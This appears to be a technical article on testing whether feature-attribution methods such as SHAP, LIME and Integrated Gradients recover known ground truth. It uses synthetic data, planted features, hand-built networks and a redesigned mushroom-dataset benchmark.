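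Artificial data have one great advantage over the mushrooms, which is that no feature needs to have a substitute. mlverse's *Interpretation tools*, a guide to a TabNet program, gives code for simplified versions of both datasets. Its Syn2 has ten independent columns of random numbers, and the label is "yes" when columns 3 to 6 add up to more than zero. Suppose a model ignores one of those four columns. The sum of the other three has a correlation of $\sqrt{3/4}$ with the full sum, so the model's accuracy is at most

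$$1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{\tfrac34}=\frac56=83.3\%.$$

Any model that does clearly better than this must use all four columns. In the guide's own run, the combined scores for Syn2 were as expected, although the first of TabNet's three steps put a lot of weight on irrelevant columns.

*ChaosMining* (2024) hid a few predictive features among irrelevant ones (100 by default) and, instead of judging the results by eye, counted how many of each method's top-ranked features were predictive. Plain gradients usually beat both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. This fits Koenen and Wright's finding that plain gradients can separate relevant from irrelevant features even when they measure contributions badly. All the methods did worse when the network predicted worse, so a low score on artificial data may be due to the network rather than the method.

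### A planted feature that the model must use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to force a model to use a chosen feature in real data. They first weaken the link between the data and the labels by keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. No model can then expect an accuracy above

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

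from the original features. Next they alter the inputs according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labeled positive. A model that clearly exceeds $p^*$ on new images must use the watermark.

They tried this on photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse, with $r=0.5$, which gives each photograph either label with equal probability. The planted feature was a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy on their test images. With 200 test images, a model that didn't use the planted feature would do this about once in $10^{44}$ attempts, so nearly all of the importance should have fallen on the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods, but when the region covered 40% of the image, it put only 69% of the importance there on average. Random scores would have put 40% there.

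The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent. A network can call an image negative because the watermark is missing, so Zhou and colleagues also treat the place where it would have been as relevant. They point out that some earlier tests didn't, and so could have rejected correct explanations.

Their experiment with text gives reason for caution about using attention to measure feature importance. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The networks were over 97% accurate, so they must have used the articles. Yet articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, got only 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. This result may not apply to TabNet's masks, because TabNet masks the input features themselves, whereas the text networks apply attention to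 word representations that already include information from neighboring words. Zhou and colleagues also tested models that pass only selected words to the classifier, which is closer to TabNet's design, and nearly all of these selected the articles almost perfectly. But when a review also contained articles unrelated to its label, the models sometimes selected those too.

No mushroom in the dataset has a universal veil, so an evaluator could use that value to plant a feature. The evaluator would replace every label with a coin flip, then give a universal veil to each mushroom labeled poisonous. Any model that scored well above 50% accuracy on held-out rows would have to rely on veil-type, which should then get nearly all the importance. Recognizing the species wouldn't help, because mushrooms of the same species would have random labels.

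The procedure gives a precise answer only when the planted feature is the only source of information about the label. If the original features still carry some, the model can use both. For a nearly perfect model with $r=0.8$, Zhou and colleagues calculate that the planted feature's Shapley share could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. The test also can't check how a method divides credit among several features that work together.

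### Models with known contributions

Carmichael and Scheirer built the answer into the model, as a sum of separate parts:

$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where each part $f_j$ uses a small set of features $D_j$. The true contribution of a part is simply its value. The difficulty comes when a part uses two features. Suppose a mushroom model adds one number for odor and another for the combination of gill size and stalk surface. SHAP gives gill size and stalk surface separate scores, but the model has no separate contribution for either. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add the two scores together and compare the total with the value of the combined part.

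One study tested five methods on 2,000 generated formulas. The errors of all five grew as the formulas included more features and more interactions. SHAP did best overall. LIME's average errors are misleadingly low because it often failed to produce any explanation for the harder formulas. On real credit data, LIME's error was 0.949 for a model made of smooth curves and 0.193 for a neural network, compared with 0.003 and 0.001 for SHAP. On this scale, 1 means the scores' proportions are unrelated to the true ones.

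Because the test adds up the scores of interacting features, it can't show whether a method divides the credit for an interaction correctly. A method that gave gill size all the credit for its interaction with stalk surface would still pass, because the total would be the same. When interactions link all the features in a chain, the test can compare only the total for all of them.

### Networks with weights set by hand

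A network trained on designed data may still ignore some of the designed features, so Zhang and colleagues set the weights themselves. Their main network, AttributionLab's equivalent of an image classifier, decides which of several colors covers the most pixels. It recognizes a color with

$$C(r,g,b)=\text{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\bigr),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each $I$ is 1 if the pixel has the right amount of red, green or blue and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matches. Every colored pixel matters equally, so the correct explanation is known for each pixel.

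Integrated Gradients failed this test with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the images' true background color, which is almost black. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

Zhang and colleagues also made the network respond erratically to colors outside its design, to imitate a trained network given unfamiliar data. They then tried a popular substitute for ground truth, which inserts pixels in order of importance and tracks the output. Its ranking of the methods correlated with the true ranking at 0.42 without the erratic responses and only 0.02 with them. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues had already given a network's unreliable behavior on unfamiliar inputs as a reason to distrust such tests.

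Lee and colleagues turned this approach into XAI-Units, a collection of small tests. Most pair an artificial dataset with a network hand-built to do one thing, such as let one feature cancel another or compute a logical AND. The team also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table shows some of the average squared errors.

| Method | Canceling features, hand-built | Canceling features, trained | Logical AND, hand-built |
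|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 |
| SHAP's general-purpose program | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.355 |
| LIME with a lasso | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.058 |

The second and third methods both estimate Shapley values, so the third's much larger errors probably come from its approximation. Comparing other rows requires more care because Lee and colleagues calculated the correct scores by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero, and this choice favors some definitions of importance over others.

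XAI-Units also exposed a fault in the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used software library. One of the benchmark's networks has inputs that raise the score of every class equally and so never affect the prediction. DeepLIFT should ignore these inputs, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues applied DeepLIFT as its inventors recommend. A test that only checked whether odor ranked high could easily have missed this fault.

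### Features that only cancel noise

Even when the right answer is built into a test, researchers disagree about how to treat features that help a model but are unrelated to the label. Suppose someone weighs a basket of mushrooms and wants to know the weight of the mushrooms alone. The basket's weight is unrelated to the mushrooms' weight, but subtracting it from the total gives the mushrooms' weight. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

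Suppose the mushrooms and the basket each weigh 1 or 3 kg, independently and with equal probability. The scale shows 4 kg and the basket weighs 1 kg, so the model subtracts and outputs 3 kg, which is 1 kg above the average. Interventional Shapley values attribute all of this difference to the basket, because the scale reading is exactly average and the basket is 1 kg lighter than average. Conditional Shapley values split the difference equally between the two features, because knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at the average.

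Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, consider any credit for the basket a mistake. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label or was used to construct it. They argue that people often expect an explanation to show what is related to the outcome, and that crediting a suppressor can lead a doctor, for example, to a false conclusion about a disease.

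One study tested 16 methods on images of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks against noisy backgrounds. One version used smoothed noise, so background pixels carried information about the noise covering the shapes and could act as suppressors. Most methods assigned more importance to the background in this version. In two of the four tasks, a simple edge-detection filter that did not use the model beat nearly all of the methods.

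Zhang and colleagues' definition leads to the opposite verdict. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies the features that influence the output, and the basket's weight clearly influences it. Zhou and colleagues distinguish features that change a model's predictions from features that improve its performance, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because they assume that relying on a feature independent of the label can only hurt performance. That assumption holds for a random white border but not for the basket.

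For someone checking a model, assigning importance to the basket's weight seems right, because the model's predictions would be wrong if that weight were recorded wrongly. It would be a mistake to conclude that heavy baskets tend to hold fewer mushrooms. The poor results in *XAI-TRIS* are therefore hard to interpret. Clark and colleagues didn't establish which background pixels their networks used, so some of the attributions they counted as errors may have accurately described the networks.

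### A better mushroom test

These ideas can be combined into a test that keeps most of the mushroom data. Take the 8,124 rows and choose three attributes with two values each: stalk shape, gill size and bruising. Redraw these three columns with independent coin flips, then discard the old labels and apply a new rule with a switch, as in Syn4:

- If the stalk widens, the mushroom is poisonous when its gills are narrow.
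- If the stalk tapers, the mushroom is poisonous when it bruises.

The redrawing matters because the original columns share so much information. Without it, a model could reproduce the new labels from other attributes that identify the species. The other 19 attributes keep their original values and their correlations with one another, but after the redrawing they contain no information about the new labels, so all of them, including odor, are negative controls.

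A model that ignores any one of the three relevant attributes has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. Without stalk shape, for instance, the label is certain only when gill size and bruising indicate the same one, which happens half the time. In the remaining cases, the model can do no better than chance. A model with nearly perfect accuracy on held-out rows must therefore use all three attributes.

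The evaluator should still check that the model has learned the rule itself. The three attributes have eight combinations, and trying all of them in every row takes only 64,992 predictions. If the model gets every one right, with probabilities close to 0 or 1, the other attributes' values in those rows hardly affect its predictions. SHAP and LIME also combine values of those attributes from different rows, so the evaluator should test such mixtures too. If 10,000 random mixtures produce no errors, the true error rate on them is probably below 0.03%.

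The correct Shapley values then follow from the rule. Take a mushroom with a widening stalk, narrow gills and no bruising, which the rule labels poisonous. Let $s$, $g$ and $b$ stand for knowing its stalk shape, gill size and bruising, and let $v$ be the expected output. With nothing known, $v=0.5$. The other values are

$$v(s)=0.5,\quad v(g)=0.75,\quad v(b)=0.25,\quad v(s,g)=1,\quad v(s,b)=v(g,b)=0.5,\quad v(s,g,b)=1.$$

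Averaging over the six orders gives stalk shape

$$\phi_s=\tfrac13(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac16(1-0.75)+\tfrac16(0.5-0.25)+\tfrac13(1-0.5)=0.25.$$

The same calculation gives 0.375 for gill size and −0.125 for bruising. The interventional and conditional versions give the same values here because the three attributes are independent of each other and of everything else, so the test doesn't depend on which version is right.

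The correct answer for LIME is different and depends on how heavily it weights altered copies close to the original. This answer is easy to calculate at the extremes of that weighting.

| Attribute | Shapley value | LIME, all copies weighted equally | LIME, only the closest copies count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalk shape | +0.25 | 0 | +1 |
| Gill size | +0.375 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Bruising | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0 |
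| Each of the other 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three columns differ on the relevant attributes, but all have zero for the other 19. An evaluator can therefore check whether both methods give those 19 attributes a score of zero, and compare each method's remaining scores with the answer that method is supposed to produce.

Integrated Gradients also depends on what a network does between 0 and 1, where there are no mushrooms. Two networks that follow the rule equally well can have different scores. A hand-built network avoids this. If $s$, $g$ and $b$ now equal 1 for a widening stalk, narrow gills and bruising, and 0 otherwise, the network

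$$f=\text{ReLU}(s+g-1)+\text{ReLU}(b-s)$$

follows the rule exactly. Averaged over all eight combinations as baselines, Integrated Gradients gives 0.25, 0.375 and −0.125, the same as the Shapley values. With a single baseline that has a 0 for all three attributes, it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

The switch also exposes errors in methods that don't use the model. Stalk shape alone doesn't help predict the label, so its information gain would be about zero. But when the absolute Shapley values are averaged over all eight combinations, stalk shape gets 20% of the total, and gill size and bruising get 40% each. Strictly requiring features to be associated with the label would wrongly exclude stalk shape too. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features used to construct the label.

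A method could still do well on one rule by luck, although a random ranking puts the right three attributes on top only once in 1,540 tries on average. It could also do well because it favors certain attributes, such as those with many values. Repeating the test with different attributes guards against both. If we leave out veil-type and divide the values of each attribute with more than two values into two groups, there are 3,990 ways to choose the switch and the two attributes it selects between. Testing even 30 of these, with several networks for each, would be far more informative than one score for odor. Some tests should use other kinds of rule, such as one that requires two conditions at once.

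The evaluator could then put redundancy back in a controlled way by adding a copy of the gill size column to the table before training. Changing one of the two columns at a time would show which of them the network uses.

### The larger mushroom dataset

Replacing the 1987 table with a larger one is simpler but solves less. In *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (2024), Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues studied how people understand explanations, using the 173-species dataset that Wagner and colleagues simulated. They trained XGBoost on its 20 attributes and reached 99.97% accuracy. They then interviewed 39 people who were working through explanations from SHAP, LIME and two other methods. The participants were 13 mushroom experts, 8 students with a background in data science, and 18 students of the social sciences and humanities.

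The larger dataset removes the dependence on odor and includes measurements such as cap diameter, so it can test methods on numbers as well as categories. But it has no short published rule to use as the right answer, so evaluators have less to check against than with the 1987 data. Its rows are still variations on a limited number of descriptions, so the 99.97% may largely reflect recognition of familiar species.

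The interviews test whether people can follow an explanation, but people can follow a wrong explanation as easily as a right one. For example, a reader might not notice that the study's LIME chart had left out a feature the model uses. Bobek and colleagues averaged LIME's scores over many mushrooms and dropped features whose average was near zero or whose influence varied too much. For a model that follows the switch rule, such a chart could omit stalk shape altogether, because its positive and negative scores cancel out.

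### Whether the results carry over

A method might behave differently on a natural dataset with an ordinary trained model than it does in these tests. Zhang et al. and Lee et al. both acknowledge this about hand-built networks, and the XAI-Units results partly support it. For canceling features, LIME with a lasso had about half the error of Integrated Gradients on the hand-built network but almost twice the error on the trained one, so someone who relied on the hand-built results alone could have chosen the worse method. Lee et al. suspect that the trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so that fewer gradients vanish.

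Other results carried over better from one model to another. Lee and colleagues trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a certain word, then checked whether five methods attributed the response to that word. They tested two versions of the model, one of which gave the response much more reliably. The methods ranked in the same order on both, although for the less reliable version the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between prompts.

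Carmichael and Scheirer answer the objection by arguing that a method that fails on a simple model shouldn't be trusted on a complicated one. Their argument is reasonable when the failure comes from something that natural data also contain, such as interactions. It is less convincing when the failure comes from a peculiarity of the hand-built network, as the vanishing gradients may have done. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a natural model can combine difficulties that the test kept apart.

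The objection has less force against planted features and the redesigned mushroom test, which use ordinary trained networks and mostly real columns. Zhou and colleagues recommend going further, with a "dry run" on the data to be explained. A bank could copy its loan records, replace the outcomes with coin flips, and alter the postcodes so that they reveal the new outcomes. If its attribution method then failed to find the postcode in an accurate model, the bank would have good reason not to rely on the method to check its real model. If the method succeeded, it might still miss a weaker effect of postcode that is spread across several correlated features in the real model.
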